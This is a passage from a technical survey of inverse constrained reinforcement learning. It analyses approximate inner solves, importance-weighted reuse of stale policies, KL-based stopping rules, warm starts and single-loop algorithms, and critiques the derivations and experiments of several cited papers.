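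The original proof drops the term C_cᵢ(πᵢ) − C_cᵢ(π_E), because an exact solve guarantees that it is never positive. With an approximate solve, this term equals vᵢ and has to stay in. Averaging over the N rounds shows that at least one of the policies satisfies

C_c*(π) − C_c*(π_E) ≤ εT + v̄ and J(π) ≥ J(π_E) − u,

where ε is still the average regret and v̄ is the average of the vᵢ. If the learner estimates each candidate's excess cost over the expert from samples, with an error of at most s, the safety bound grows by another 2s. The reward bound uses the worst shortfall because the theorem doesn't identify which round produced the safe policy.

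More outer updates reduce εT but not v̄. In the earlier example, with 1,000 steps and an average regret of 0.01, policies that exceed their budgets by an average of 5 raise the bound from 10 to 15. A hundred times as many outer updates would typically reduce the bound to 6, but only better inner solves could bring it below 5. Kim and colleagues' budget allowance also counts towards v̄, so an allowance that fell steadily from 100 to zero would add about 50 to the bound if the policies used all of it.

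Since v̄ averages positive and negative values, overly cautious policies in some rounds offset overly risky ones in others, so a multiplier that swings evenly around the right level does little harm to the safety bound. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) reports a similar pattern for a multiplier that limits the expert's cost under the learned constraint in the outer update. On a grid world, this multiplier oscillated during training, but the learned constraint was reasonable, if noisy. That constraint was an average over five seeds, which would itself smooth out some of the noise, and other training measures were poor.

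The extended guarantee covers only the policy that the learner stored in the successful round. A new policy trained later on the same constraint may exceed the budget by more, because it comes from another approximate solve. This matters for ICRL because people usually want to reuse the constraint.

Results on the speed task show how hard it is to distinguish errors in the inner solve from errors in the learned constraint. After ten outer updates, Kim and colleagues' learned speed limit was within 0.006 of the true one, but the policy's true cost was still about 22 per episode higher than the expert's. An imprecise inner solve may have caused this excess. The small error in the limit could also have caused it, because a policy that runs just below a limit 0.006 too high can break the true limit at many steps.

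### What an exact solve learns

Even a perfect inner solve may not recover the rule the expert had in mind. Qadri and colleagues prove that, when the demonstrations cover every safe state, a perfect solve recovers all the states from which failure is unavoidable, which control engineers call the backward reachable tube of the failure set. The size of this tube depends on how well the robot can brake and steer.

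Qadri and colleagues also prove that an expert behaves the same whether avoiding the failure set or the tube. An expert who never fails can never enter the tube, because failure is unavoidable from inside it. An expert who stays out of the tube also never fails, because the tube contains the failure set. We therefore cannot tell from safe demonstrations which of the two rules the expert follows.

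The experiments used a simulated car that had to drive around a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed it. The car's default forward speed was 0.6. In the agile version, the controls could change this by up to 1.5, so the car could reverse at 0.9, slightly faster than the disturbance could push it. In the less agile version, the controls could change it by only 0.7, so the car could reverse at no more than 0.1 and could not always back away from the obstacle. The tube is therefore larger for the less agile car.

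Qadri and colleagues computed both tubes numerically and compared them with constraints learned from about 200 start and goal combinations. The learned constraints resembled the tubes, and the less agile car's constraint extended further beyond the obstacle. They attribute the remaining errors to gaps in the demonstrations. They had limited the number of tasks because each one needed its own inner solve. Those solves used a large fixed penalty, so the experiment doesn't test whether a Lagrangian solver would do as well.

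A constraint that looks too large may therefore be correct for the robot that produced the demonstrations but wrong for another robot. According to Qadri and colleagues' analysis, a constraint learned from a very agile robot transfers safely to a clumsier one, because it is close to the failure set and the new robot can work out its own safety margin. If the constraint is learned from the clumsier robot instead, the agile robot is given a margin it doesn't need. A constraint learned from a moderately agile robot also makes a clumsy one too cautious, because the clumsy robot adds its own margin to the one already built into the constraint.

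This analysis is consistent with the successful transfers by Anwar and colleagues. Their constraint was a limit on position, and a walking robot that can stop quickly has a tube only slightly larger than the forbidden region. For systems with more momentum, Qadri and colleagues propose learning a separate constraint for each of several robots and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. The result would be closer to the true failure set, but each additional robot would need its own demonstrations and series of inner solves.

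## Several constraint updates from one policy

A small change to ζ often changes the best policy only a little, so trajectories from the old policy still contain much of the information needed for the next outer update. Anwar and colleagues therefore train policies less often, making up to ten outer updates after each inner solve. They correct for the outdated policy by weighting its trajectories with importance sampling, a standard way of estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another.

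The joint-training illustration has 100 outer updates and 100,000 environment steps per inner solve. Making ten outer updates per solve would reduce policy training from 10 million steps to 1 million. The published algorithm also runs the stale policy again before every outer update. If each run collects ten episodes of 1,000 steps, these runs add another 1 million steps, so the total falls from 11 million to 2 million. Collecting trajectories only once per inner solve would reduce the total to 1.1 million. On their conference poster, Anwar and colleagues justify the weights by the reuse of old samples, so their code may collect trajectories only once per solve.

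### Deriving the weight

Write ζ_old for the feasibility function that the stale policy was trained on, and ζ_new for the current one. The maximum-entropy policy for ζ_old follows a trajectory with probability exp(β r(τ)) ζ_old(τ) / Z_old, and the policy for ζ_new has the same formula with the new function and its own constant. When one is divided by the other, the reward cancels:

P_new(τ) / P_old(τ) = ω(τ) · Z_old / Z_new, where ω(τ) = ζ_new(τ) / ζ_old(τ).

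The learner can compute ω(τ) by running the old and new constraint networks on the same trajectory. It can't compute either Z directly, but the average of ω over the stale policy's trajectories equals Z_new / Z_old. The policy's half of the likelihood gradient is therefore

E_new[∇log ζ_new(τ)] = E_old[ω(τ) ∇log ζ_new(τ)] / E_old[ω(τ)].

This formula is exact if the stale policy is the maximum-entropy policy for ζ_old. Anwar and colleagues simplify it by treating Z_new and Z_old as equal, which removes the denominator, and by weighting each step of a trajectory separately instead of using the product of all the ratios.

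### Treating the normalising constants as equal

Suppose the stale policy for the three routes comes from the unconstrained problem, and outer updates have since lowered ζ(A) from 1 to 0.1. Trips on A now have a weight of 0.1, and trips on B and C keep a weight of 1.

| Route | Stale policy's share | Weight | Share times weight | Divided by the mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.166 |
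| B | 0.245 | 1 | 0.245 | 0.610 |
| C | 0.090 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.224 |

Dividing the weights by their mean, 0.401, gives exactly the shares of a newly trained policy. Without the division, the shares have the right proportions but add up to only 0.401, so the downward pressure on A and C is 60% too weak. On B, the expert's share minus the policy's share is 0.755 instead of 0.390. The unnormalised weights are still much better than no weights, which would leave the pressure on A at 0.665.

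Whenever ζ falls along the policy's trajectories and rises nowhere, the mean weight is below 1 and the policy's half of the gradient is too small. In one line of their derivation, Anwar and colleagues put the mean weight at exactly 1, which contradicts the formula they give for it a few lines earlier. In the final step they assume only that the two constants are close, arguing that a stopping rule limits how far ζ can move.

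### Weighting each step separately

The second simplification weights each step (s, a) by ζ_new(s, a) / ζ_old(s, a), regardless of the rest of the trajectory. To derive this weight, Anwar and colleagues replace the average of a product with a product of averages, which is valid only if the ratio at one step is independent of the ratios at the others.

Suppose route A consists of an approach road followed by a bridge, and only the bridge's ζ has dropped to 0.1. A new policy would use the approach road on 16.6% of trips, because the road leads only to the bridge. But the road's ratio is still 1, so the per-step method leaves its share at 66.5%, about four times the correct figure. Dividing by the mean weight at that step doesn't help, since every trip has a weight of 1 there. The next outer update therefore penalises the approach road far too heavily, and part of the constraint can spread backwards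 from the bridge to harmless places.

*Importance Sampling Techniques for Policy Optimization* describes per-decision importance sampling, which shortens the product in the related problem of estimating one policy's expected reward from another policy's trajectories. It gives a reward at time t the weight of the trajectory only up to t. This reduces the variance without adding bias, because a reward does not depend on later actions. The same shortcut fails with ratios of ζ, because the right weight for a step can depend on later steps. For example, an agent avoids the approach road because of the bridge that comes after it. Ratios of action probabilities would account for the bridge, but computing them requires the new policy, which the learner is trying to avoid training.

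### Effective sample size

Uneven weights also waste data. The usual measure is the effective sample size, (Σω)² / Σω², which is roughly the number of fresh samples that would give an equally accurate estimate. Of 100 trips by the stale policy, about 67 take route A and now count for a tenth each, so the effective sample size is 47.

This percentage is a kind of average over everything the learner might estimate. With normalised weights, the learner needs about 2.4 times as many stale trips as fresh ones to estimate C's share to a given accuracy, because the stale policy rarely takes C. It needs fewer stale trips than fresh ones to estimate A's share to the same accuracy, because the stale policy often takes A.

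*X-MEN* (2022), which learns a reward under known constraints, uses importance sampling to estimate a similar gradient. The variance of the estimate depends on the squares of the importance weights, so a few large weights can account for most of the error. *X-MEN* addresses this by adapting the sampling distribution during training. In the simplest case, where the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the sampling distribution uses the latest reward parameters at every iteration. Doing the same in ICRL would require a new policy for every change in ζ, which importance sampling is supposed to avoid.

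### Why long trajectories make this worse

A trajectory's weight is the product of one factor per step, so small changes compound. If the factors are independent, the effective shares multiply too. The table shows the result for 1,000 steps, the length of a Half-Cheetah episode.

| Variation in the weight at each step (standard deviation relative to the mean) | Effective share of the trajectories |
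|---|---|
| 1% | 90% |
| 5% | 8% |
| 10% | 0.005% |

Steps in a real episode are not independent. A robot that enters a region where ζ has fallen tends to stay there for many steps, so the episode's weight shrinks much faster than the table suggests. The mean weight also drifts. If ζ falls by only 0.1% at every step, the mean weight over 1,000 steps is 0.37, so the two normalising constants differ by about as much as they did on the three routes.

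Per-step weights avoid this collapse. With 5% variation, their effective share is above 99% at every step. However, weights so close to 1 hardly affect the stale policy's gradient, even though the small changes may add up to a very different policy. When ζ has changed sharply at a few steps, as at the bridge, the per-step method corrects much more, but only at those steps.

### Routes that the stale policy never takes

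Reweighting cannot add trajectories that are missing from the sample. Without an entropy term, as in the experiments by Anwar and colleagues, a stale policy may always take A. After ζ(A) falls to 0.1, every trip has the same weight, and dividing by the mean weight gives A a share of 1 again. A newly trained policy might have moved to B entirely. The effective sample size is still 100%, so it does not reveal the problem. Without the division, A's share would be 0.1, which at least reduces the pressure on A, though by accident.

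### The stopping rule

To keep the stale policy from becoming too outdated, Anwar and colleagues stop the series of outer updates early if the old and new policies differ too much. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two policies, so they check both orders. The forward divergence D(π_old‖π_new) averages over the old policy's trajectories, and the reverse divergence D(π_new‖π_old) averages over the new policy's. With ω̄ for the mean of ω(τ), their bounds are

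D(π_old‖π_new) ≤ 2 log ω̄

and

D(π_new‖π_old) ≤ E_old[(ω(τ) − ω̄) log ω(τ)] / ω̄.

After each outer update, the learner computes the two bounds from the whole-trajectory weights, which the gradient doesn't use. It trains a new policy if the first bound has reached 10 or the second has reached 2.5, but it keeps the update that crossed the threshold.

The forward bound is wrong as printed. For two equally likely trajectories with weights 1 and 0.5, the mean weight is 0.75, so the printed upper bound is 2 log 0.75 = −0.58. But a divergence is never negative, and here it is 0.06. The error comes from the appendix, where the derivation uses ω for ζ_old/ζ_new in one term and for ζ_new/ζ_old in the other. When the constraint only tightens, no weight exceeds 1, so the printed bound is never positive and this check never triggers. It could trigger only if the constraint loosened enough for the mean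 weight to reach e⁵, or about 148.

No bound is necessary, because the forward divergence can be written exactly as log ω̄ − E_old[log ω(τ)]. The learner already has both terms.

The reverse bound does hold. For the same two trajectories it gives 0.116, and the true reverse divergence is 0.057. The bound always equals the sum of the reverse and forward divergences, here 0.057 and 0.059. Keeping it below 2.5 therefore keeps both divergences below 2.5, so a corrected forward check with a threshold of 10 would be redundant. The misprint does little harm as long as the reverse check works.

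A threshold of 2.5 is loose, though. On the three routes, the reverse bound is only 1.15 when ζ(A) has fallen to 0.1, so the updates would continue until ζ(A) reached about 0.019. At that point the mean weight is 0.35 and the effective sample size is 36%. The rule therefore doesn't keep the two normalising constants close, and their closeness was the justification for leaving them out.

For long episodes, the threshold corresponds to an even smaller effective sample. When a trajectory's log-weight is the sum of many small independent changes, it is roughly normally distributed. The reverse bound then equals the log-weight's variance v, and the effective share is e^(−v). At v = 2.5 the share is 8%, the same as in the row for 5% variation above, so a hundred trajectories would have an effective sample size of about eight if the learner used whole-trajectory weights.

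The learner also has to estimate the bound from a limited number of trajectories. With only one trajectory, ω(τ) equals ω̄, so the estimate is zero however much the constraint has changed.

### The Half-Cheetah ablation

Anwar and colleagues tested the two devices on Half-Cheetah by comparing four versions of the method: neither device, the stopping rule alone, the weights alone, and both together. For each version, they varied the maximum number of outer updates per inner solve and averaged the results over five seeds. They plotted the reward and the number of violations per time step during training, alongside the best results of the full method, and concluded that both devices are important to the method's success.

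This is reasonable evidence that reusing a policy without safeguards can go wrong, but it comes from a single robot and a single position limit. The experiment did not vary the simplifications, so normalised weights might work better than the published ones. If the code follows the printed formulas, the benefit of early stopping came mostly or entirely from the reverse check. Anwar and colleagues give no running times, so the amount of computation saved is unknown.

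Another test of the full method gave weaker results. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* used it as a baseline on two grid worlds and two cart-pole tasks, with its published settings apart from a few shared ones. On the cart-pole task that required moving right, the mean squared error of the learned constraint was 0.21 for the baseline and 0.02 for the paper's own method. On the first grid world, the errors were much closer, at 0.11 for the baseline and 0.08 for the paper's method. The paper suggests that the baseline may need separate tuning for each constraint, so these errors can't be attributed specifically to the weights.

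### What later methods did with the weights

The same paper also makes many outer updates per policy, but uses its weights for a different purpose. It compares the expert with a mixture of all the policies trained so far. Some of the mixture's trajectories resemble the expert's, and raising their cost conflicts with keeping the expert's cost low. To give these trajectories less weight, the method fits a density model to the expert's states and actions. A step counts as unlike the expert's if its negative log-probability under this model is more than one standard deviation above the expert's average, and a trajectory's weight is the fraction of its steps that meet this criterion. Policies with higher average weights also contribute more trajectories to the mixture.

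On the three routes, trips on B would have a weight of 0 and trips on A and C a weight of 1. If the mixture contained only the unconstrained policy, A would get a share of 0.88 and C 0.12, whatever the current value of ζ(A). These weights direct the update to places where the policies went and the expert didn't, but they don't estimate what a new policy would do. They are normalised by their sum, unlike the weights of Anwar and colleagues. In the paper's own comparison, these normalised weights had a minor benefit.

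Methods based on the constraint game don't need importance weights. Their outer update, which Yang and Sibai describe as training a classifier, treats the policy as fixed and contains no normalising constant that depends on the constraint. Kim and colleagues could therefore take 250 gradient steps on the constraint in each round without correction.

In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2023) dropped the weights and returned to one outer update per policy. Their learned cost is a weighted sum of features that a neural network computes from the state and action. After each round of policy training, they sample new trajectories and take a single gradient step on the feature weights and the network. This step raises the cost of features that appear more often in the policy's trajectories than in the expert's. For small problems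 with a finite number of states and fixed features, they prove that the method converges if the policy adapts faster than the cost.

Over ten seeds, Baert and colleagues got higher rewards and fewer violations than the method of Anwar and colleagues on Half-Cheetah, Walker and the pendulum, and similar results on Ant. Their advantage was slight when they transferred the learned constraints to other robots. These results show that a method can do well without reusing stale policies, but they don't isolate the effect of dropping the weights, because Baert and colleagues also made other changes, such as using a form of entropy suited to random dynamics and pre-training the feature network. On Swimmer, their best setting with pre-training violated the constraint at 0.2% of time steps, compared with 22% without it.

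The *Confidence Aware* method also alternates one inner solve with one outer update. Its published algorithm estimates the normalising constant from the current policy and has no weights for stale policies.

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues is harder to classify. Its maximum-entropy baseline is the method of Anwar and colleagues, with several settings taken from the original code. Liu and colleagues describe estimating the gradient with samples from the current policy and mention neither weights nor a stopping rule, but their implementation may include both. The baseline's 40% violation rate on Half-Cheetah is therefore not clear evidence for or against reweighting.

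Using one outer update per policy avoids the errors described here but requires up to ten times as many rounds of policy training. Each round can be much shorter if the learner continues training the previous policy instead of starting from scratch.

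## Warm starts and partial inner solves

After a small outer update, the previous policy may already be close to the new optimum, so the learner can start the next inner solve from that policy (a warm start) and stop training before convergence (a partial solve). This takes fewer environment steps per outer update, but the outer update then relies on a policy that has not fully adapted to the current constraint.

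### What the learner can carry over

| Carried over | Effect of an outer update |
|---|---|
| Policy | still usable, but best for the old constraint |
| Reward value function | stays accurate until the policy changes, because the known reward is the same |
| Cost value function | out of date at once, because it predicts totals of the old cost |
| Multiplier | may be too high or too low, because it is a price per unit of the old cost |
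| Replay buffer (SAC's stored experience) | states, actions and rewards stay correct, but stored costs do not |

The stored costs are easy to correct, and Hugessen and colleagues do this by recomputing the learned cost every time they draw a batch from the buffer. Correcting the cost value function takes longer because the learner has to retrain it. If ζ changes by 0.01 at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the predicted total cost for the same policy can be wrong by 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, far more than a typical ICRL budget.

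Carrying over the multiplier helps after a small outer update but can hurt after a large one. In the three-route example, suppose only route A has a learned cost, the budget is 0.05, and the learner computes the exact policy before every dual step of size 1. If an outer update lowers ζ(A) from 0.12 to 0.1, the correct multiplier falls from 3.97 to 3.91. With the old multiplier, the policy's cost is immediately within 10% of the budget, whereas a learner that restarts the multiplier from zero needs nearly 60 dual steps to get that close.

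If the update instead lowers ζ(A) from 0.5 to 0.1, the correct multiplier falls from 5.77 to 3.91. Multipliers fall slowly under a budget this small, so the old one takes about 80 dual steps to come down, and starting from zero would be quicker. PID control, which Kim and colleagues used for their inner solves, would not speed this up much, because its extra terms also depend on the gap between cost and budget.

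### How far the best policy moves

Warm starts work well when a small outer update changes the best policy only a little, and entropy helps ensure this. If an update changes log ζ(τ) by at most h on every trajectory, the normalising constant Z changes by a factor of at most e^h. The probability of any trajectory under the maximum-entropy policy then changes by a factor of at most e^(2h), so for h = 0.1 it rises by at most 22%. But in a 1,000-step episode, h = 0.1 allows log ζ to change by an average of only 0.0001 per step.

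Without entropy, a small change in the learned cost can make the best policy jump when the constraint is nearly hard. Suppose only routes B and C are available, with rewards of 1 and 0, and C has no learned cost. If B has a learned cost of c and the budget is δ, the best policy takes B on a share δ/c of trips, or on every trip if c is at most δ. Suppose an outer update raises c from 0 to 0.01. With a budget of 0.05, the best policy still takes B on every trip. With a budget of 0.001, B's share drops from 100% to 10%, and with a budget of zero it drops to 0%. In these last two cases, the old policy is a poor starting point because it never takes C, which the new best policy takes on most or all trips.

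### Maximum causal entropy ICRL

Baert and colleagues initialise the policy once and keep training it between constraint updates. They train it to maximise reward and causal entropy while using certain features no more than the expert does. Causal entropy measures only the randomness of the policy's choices in each state. The entropy of a whole trajectory also includes randomness in the environment, so maximising it would favour actions with unpredictable results.

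Each feature φⱼ has its own multiplier λⱼ, which serves as its weight in the learned cost:

c(s, a) = λ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + λₖφₖ(s, a).

The multipliers are therefore part of the constraint, and the inner solve does not have to find a separate one. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the known reward alone.
2. Pre-train the feature network on data from this policy and the expert. An encoder turns each input into features, and a decoder tries to reconstruct the input from them.
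3. Train the policy to maximise reward minus learned cost, plus an entropy term.
4. Take a gradient step on the multipliers and the feature network, keeping every multiplier at or above zero.
5. Return to step 3.

On Half-Cheetah, the listed settings are 200,000 environment steps of reward-only training followed by 30 rounds of 200,000 steps, or about 6 million in all. On the pendulum, they are 200 rounds of 100,000 steps. Each round is a much longer partial solve than the 5,000 steps Hugessen and colleagues took between updates.

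Pre-training the features raised the average reward on all five benchmark robots, though some of the gains were within the noise. On Walker, the reward rose from 1,656 to 1,858, with standard errors of 71 and 44 over ten seeds. On Half-Cheetah, it rose from 3,609 to 4,085, but both standard errors were about 500. On the pendulum, pre-training cut the share of time steps that violated the constraint from 23% to 11%.

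Causal entropy seems to matter most when the environment is unpredictable. Baert and colleagues tested a grid world where the agent sometimes moved to a random neighbouring square regardless of its action. As random moves became more common, their causal-entropy method lost only a little reward and safety, while two methods based on ordinary entropy performed poorly. Their method also did much better than the other methods on the benchmark's highway tasks, where other cars behave unpredictably.

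### The two-timescale condition

The convergence proof of Baert and colleagues depends on a two-timescale condition. In the condition's usual form, the policy has step sizes aₙ and the cost function has step sizes bₙ. Both sequences have infinite sums, their squares have finite sums, and bₙ/aₙ shrinks to zero. For example, aₙ = 1/n^0.6 and bₙ = 1/n meet these requirements. The policy can then get close to its optimum for the current cost function before that function changes much.

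For the small problems with fixed features that the proof covers, repeatedly evaluating and improving the policy leads to the best policy for a given cost. The best value of the Lagrangian is a maximum of linear functions of the multipliers, so it is convex (the published proof mistakenly calls it concave), and gradient descent on the multipliers can reach a global minimum. The theorem gives no convergence rate, so it doesn't show how many policy steps are enough between cost updates.

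The experiments also train a feature network, which the proof doesn't cover. Baert and colleagues' preprint describes a single gradient step per round. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a discounted total of at most 100 for each feature, that step would change a multiplier by at most 0.01. After 30 rounds on Half-Cheetah, every multiplier would still be within 0.3 of its starting value of 1. If the experiments did use single steps, much of the learning must have happened in the feature network.

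The entropy term also had little weight in these experiments. Its coefficient, 1/β in the earlier formulas, was 0.0001 on all five robots, so a change of 0.001 in an action's long-run cost would change its odds under the ideal policy by a factor of about 22,000. Entropy therefore did little to keep the best policy from changing abruptly, and the loop's stability had to come from the small outer steps and long training rounds.

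### A single loop for learning rewards

A single-loop algorithm takes only one policy step per outer update. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, analyse such an algorithm for ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where the outer variable θ holds the parameters of an unknown reward. Each iteration has three steps:

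1. Compute Q(s, a), the expected reward and entropy that follow from taking action a in state s and then using the current policy.
2. Change the policy so that the probability of each action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)).
3. Take one gradient step on θ that raises the reward along an expert trajectory and lowers it along a trajectory from the new policy.

The proof follows eₖ, the largest difference in iteration k between the current policy's Q values and those of the best policy for the current reward. It satisfies

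eₖ ≤ γeₖ₋₁ + 2L‖θₖ − θₖ₋₁‖,

where L limits how quickly the best policy's Q values can change with θ. Each policy step multiplies the old error by at most γ, and each reward step adds some new error. If every reward step has length d, the bound on the error settles at 2Ld/(1 − γ), or 200Ld for γ = 0.99.

Zeng and colleagues set the reward step size proportional to 1/√K for a run of K iterations. The average policy error and the average squared gradient of the likelihood then shrink in proportion to 1/√K. In general, a small gradient means only that the likelihood is nearly flat, perhaps at a local optimum. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the likelihood is concave and the algorithm approaches the global optimum.

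The theorem assumes that the reward changes smoothly with θ and that, under any policy, the state distribution quickly approaches its long-run form. The policy step also uses exact Q values. These are hard to compute for a robot, so the practical version replaces this step with a few updates of soft Q-learning or SAC.

Zeng and colleagues tested the practical version on five simulated robots with a single expert trajectory each. On Half-Cheetah, the better of their two versions scored 4,473, compared with 4,376 for the strongest competing method and 5,098 for the expert. They also learned a reward on a four-legged robot and used it to train a disabled version, which scored 188. The best competing method scored 156, and training on the true reward gave 320. They trained every method to convergence and compared rewards, so these results don't show how much computation the single loop saves.

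*Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) gave guarantees for a single-loop algorithm whose reward is a neural network. The guarantees require the network to be sufficiently wide, and extending them to networks of ordinary width remains an open problem.

### Adding a multiplier to the single loop

Zeng and colleagues' result applies to ICRL almost unchanged when the multiplier λ is fixed. The learner treats r − λ(1 − ζ) as the reward and learns only the parameters of ζ. But λ multiplies L, so the same change in ζ can add 100 times as much policy error at λ = 100 as at λ = 1.

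The policy can also track a changing multiplier if the dual steps are small. Changing the multiplier by Δλ changes the penalty at each step by at most |Δλ|, so it changes the optimal Q values by at most |Δλ|/(1 − γ). This adds 2|Δλ|/(1 − γ) to the bound on eₖ.

However, this only keeps the policy close to the best one for the current multiplier. The outer update needs the best policy for the correct multiplier, which changes with ζ and may be some way off. Policy errors shrink by at least a factor of γ per step, but there is no such fixed rate for multiplier errors. On the three routes, with a cost of 1 on A and dual steps of size 1, each dual step near the solution removes a fraction P(A)(1 − P(A)) of the remaining error:

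| Budget | Error removed per dual step | Dual steps to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.75% | about 14 |
| 0.01 | 0.99% | about 70 |
| 0.001 | 0.10% | about 700 |

Larger dual steps would speed this up near the solution but overshoot from further away.

A proof for the full problem would therefore probably need three timescales, with the policy fastest, the multiplier slower and ζ slowest, and it would need to rule out budgets too close to zero. Neither Zeng and colleagues nor Baert and colleagues provides one. Baert and colleagues' formulation avoids the problem by making the multipliers part of the cost. With fixed features, reward minus cost is linear in the multipliers, so it fits the smoothness assumption of Zeng and colleagues. The only addition is that the multipliers can't be negative, which convergence proofs can usually handle. The 1/√K rate therefore probably extends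 to a single-loop version of that method with fixed features, though not with learned ones.

### Stopping after a fixed number of steps

*Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems* (Liu and Zhu, 2022) analyses partial solves when the reward is also unknown and several learners each have only some of the demonstrations. The outer level learns the constraint. The inner level takes K − 1 gradient steps to find the reward weights and a multiplier, then averages the values from all the steps. The inner problem's budget is the expert's estimated cost under the current constraint, which avoids the infeasibility that a small fixed budget can cause.

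The error of the inner solution is at most C₁/log K + C₂/√(log K), for constants C₁ and C₂. This bound shrinks so slowly that halving the second term requires raising K to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. More outer updates don't remove this error, so the constraint is guaranteed to reach a stationary point only approximately, with a remaining error proportional to 1/√(log K).

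The algorithm also restarts every inner solve from the same initial values instead of using a warm start. Each gradient step needs the policy for the current reward, constraint and multiplier, so a partial solve at this level can still involve many complete policy computations.

In the main experiment, three experts moved around a 9-by-9 grid while avoiding obstacles and each other, and each action failed 20% of the time. Four learners received 10, 20, 30 and 40 demonstrations. They never marked anything allowed as forbidden, but they missed 18% of the true constraints. Their policies collected rewards of 1,873 to 1,891, compared with 1,885 for a single learner with all 100 demonstrations and 2,003 for the experts. Dividing the data therefore did little harm. The learners behaved well without recovering the true reward, as their reward weights were off by about 75% of the length of the true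 weight vector.

In a second experiment, people steered pairs of simulated drones to doors on opposite sides of a room. Liu and Zhu used nine pairs of flights, shared between two learners, to obtain policies that reached the doors without a collision 97% of the time. The rate for Scobee and Sastry's greedy method was 84%, even though it received the learned reward as an input. Both experiments compared behaviour and constraints, but neither compared computing time.

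### Learned starting points

The learner can also get a better start from other tasks. Liu and Zhu (2024), in *Meta Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, train on a set of related tasks to find initial reward and cost parameters that adapt to a new task from a few demonstrations. The reward parameters take one gradient step from their starting point. The cost parameters η minimise the new task's loss plus

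(μ/2)‖η − ω‖²,

where ω is the learned starting point and μ controls how strongly η stays close to it. Liu and Zhu write this weight as λ, but it is not a Lagrange multiplier. The learner again takes only K − 1 gradient steps on the cost parameters.

They prove that training comes within ε of a stationary point in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², and that the error on a new task is small if the task is close enough to the training tasks. They also report good performance on new tasks from only a few demonstrations.

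This approach needs fewer demonstrations but a lot of computation in advance. Each training iteration runs the partial solve at least four times per sampled task, partly to estimate second derivatives by making small changes to the parameters. With ten gradient steps per solve and five tasks, an iteration needs about 200 policy computations. The pull towards ω may also slow learning of a prohibition that was absent from all the training tasks.

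*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more direct warm start. The learner, such as a robot that opens doors for a person in a maze, works alongside an expert whose reward is unknown. Each inner loop starts from the previous estimate of that reward and takes a limited number of gradient steps. The algorithm converges at a rate of 1/√K, where K is the number of outer iterations. The problem has no hidden constraint and no multiplier, so the result does not show whether the same convergence holds for ICRL.

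### How a warm start can trap the policy

ICRL learners often start by training on the known reward alone. Hugessen and colleagues found this helpful when they used separate value functions for reward and cost. In those versions, they trained for 500,000 environment steps before introducing the cost, compared with 5 million steps for a full run. The first outer update then compares the expert with a competent agent, since a comparison with an untrained one would reveal little about which rewards the expert gave up. The drawback is that the policy has already learned to do what the constraint forbids.

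A policy that almost always takes one route can be slow to switch to another. Suppose that, after the penalty, B is worth 1 more than A, and the learner takes exact policy-gradient steps of size 1 without entropy. If the policy starts by taking B on 10% of trips, it needs fewer than ten steps to reach 50%. If it starts at 0.1%, it needs about 500, because the gradient is proportional to the probability of taking B. Learning from sampled trips could take even longer, since a batch of 100 would usually include no trips on B.

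Old experience also stays in the replay buffer. Hugessen and colleagues' buffer holds a million transitions, so after a million environment steps, half of it still comes from the reward-only phase, and the last of this data leaves at 1.5 million steps. The learner can recompute the costs of these transitions, but they still come mainly from states that an unconstrained policy visits.

After long training on early data, neural networks may also lose some of their ability to learn from new data, which researchers call a loss of plasticity. Hugessen and colleagues argue that this is especially serious in ICRL because the known reward is fixed from the start while the learned cost keeps changing. Early training can therefore bias the networks towards the unconstrained policy.

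One remedy is behaviour cloning, or direct imitation of the expert, which Kim and colleagues alternated with constraint learning. Cloning can move a policy onto the expert's route so that it doesn't have to find the route by chance, but it also weakens the evidence for a constraint. With the three routes, moving the unconstrained policy halfway towards the expert cuts A's share from 0.665 to 0.333 and halves the pressure on A in the next outer update.

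### Resets and separate value functions

Hugessen and colleagues tried periodically resetting the last layer of the networks. A reset gives that layer new random weights and keeps the earlier layers, so the network has to relearn its outputs but can reuse the features it has already learned. They tested resets alongside separate value functions, with five seeds on each of the five benchmark robots, and none of these versions has a multiplier.

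All the modified versions also penalised the squared learned cost on the expert's data, replacing a rule that clipped the learned cost to a fixed range. This change produced the largest improvement. The table shows the results, averaged over the robots, of adding the other two changes to it.

| Added to the penalty | Feasible reward | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Resets only | little change | slightly higher |
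| Separate value functions only | slightly lower | similar |
| Both | slightly higher | slightly lower |

Each change alone produced differences that were mostly within the noise. Combining them gave a small gain that was statistically significant on only some measures. The gain was larger on Half-Cheetah and the pendulum, though results there varied a lot between seeds.

In the combined version, Hugessen and colleagues reset only the last layer of the cost value function. They suggest this may explain the gain, because the cost estimates can adapt faster without losing the learned reward estimates. The reset also fits the nested problem, since an outer update makes the cost estimates outdated.

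The ablation can't confirm this explanation, because the versions with separate value functions, and only those, started with 500,000 steps of reward-only training. Separate value functions without resets may have done slightly worse because this warm start left the policy with behaviour learned without constraints, which the resets may have helped to undo. To tell these effects apart, researchers would need to test separate value functions without the reward-only phase, both with and without resets.

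## Methods that remove a level of the nesting

Several methods change the nested structure of policy, multiplier and constraint, whereas a warm start only shortens each inner solve. The simplest method folds the multiplier into the learned cost, which leaves an ordinary reinforcement learning problem inside the outer update. Others avoid repeated policy training by working from recorded data, a learned model or the mathematical conditions for an optimum.

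### Folding the multiplier into the cost

In the constraint game of Kim and colleagues, the learner maximises over a cost c and a multiplier λ, but the two appear only as the product λc. Hugessen and colleagues use this to remove the multiplier. Suppose the class of candidate costs is closed under scaling, so that if c is a candidate, 2c and 100c are candidates too. The simpler game is then

max over c of min over π of { [J(π_E) − C_c(π_E)] − [J(π) − C_c(π)] }.

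The simpler game has the same value as the original. It is the original with λ fixed at 1, so its value can't be higher. Its value can't be lower either, because every product λc in the original is itself a candidate cost in the simpler game.

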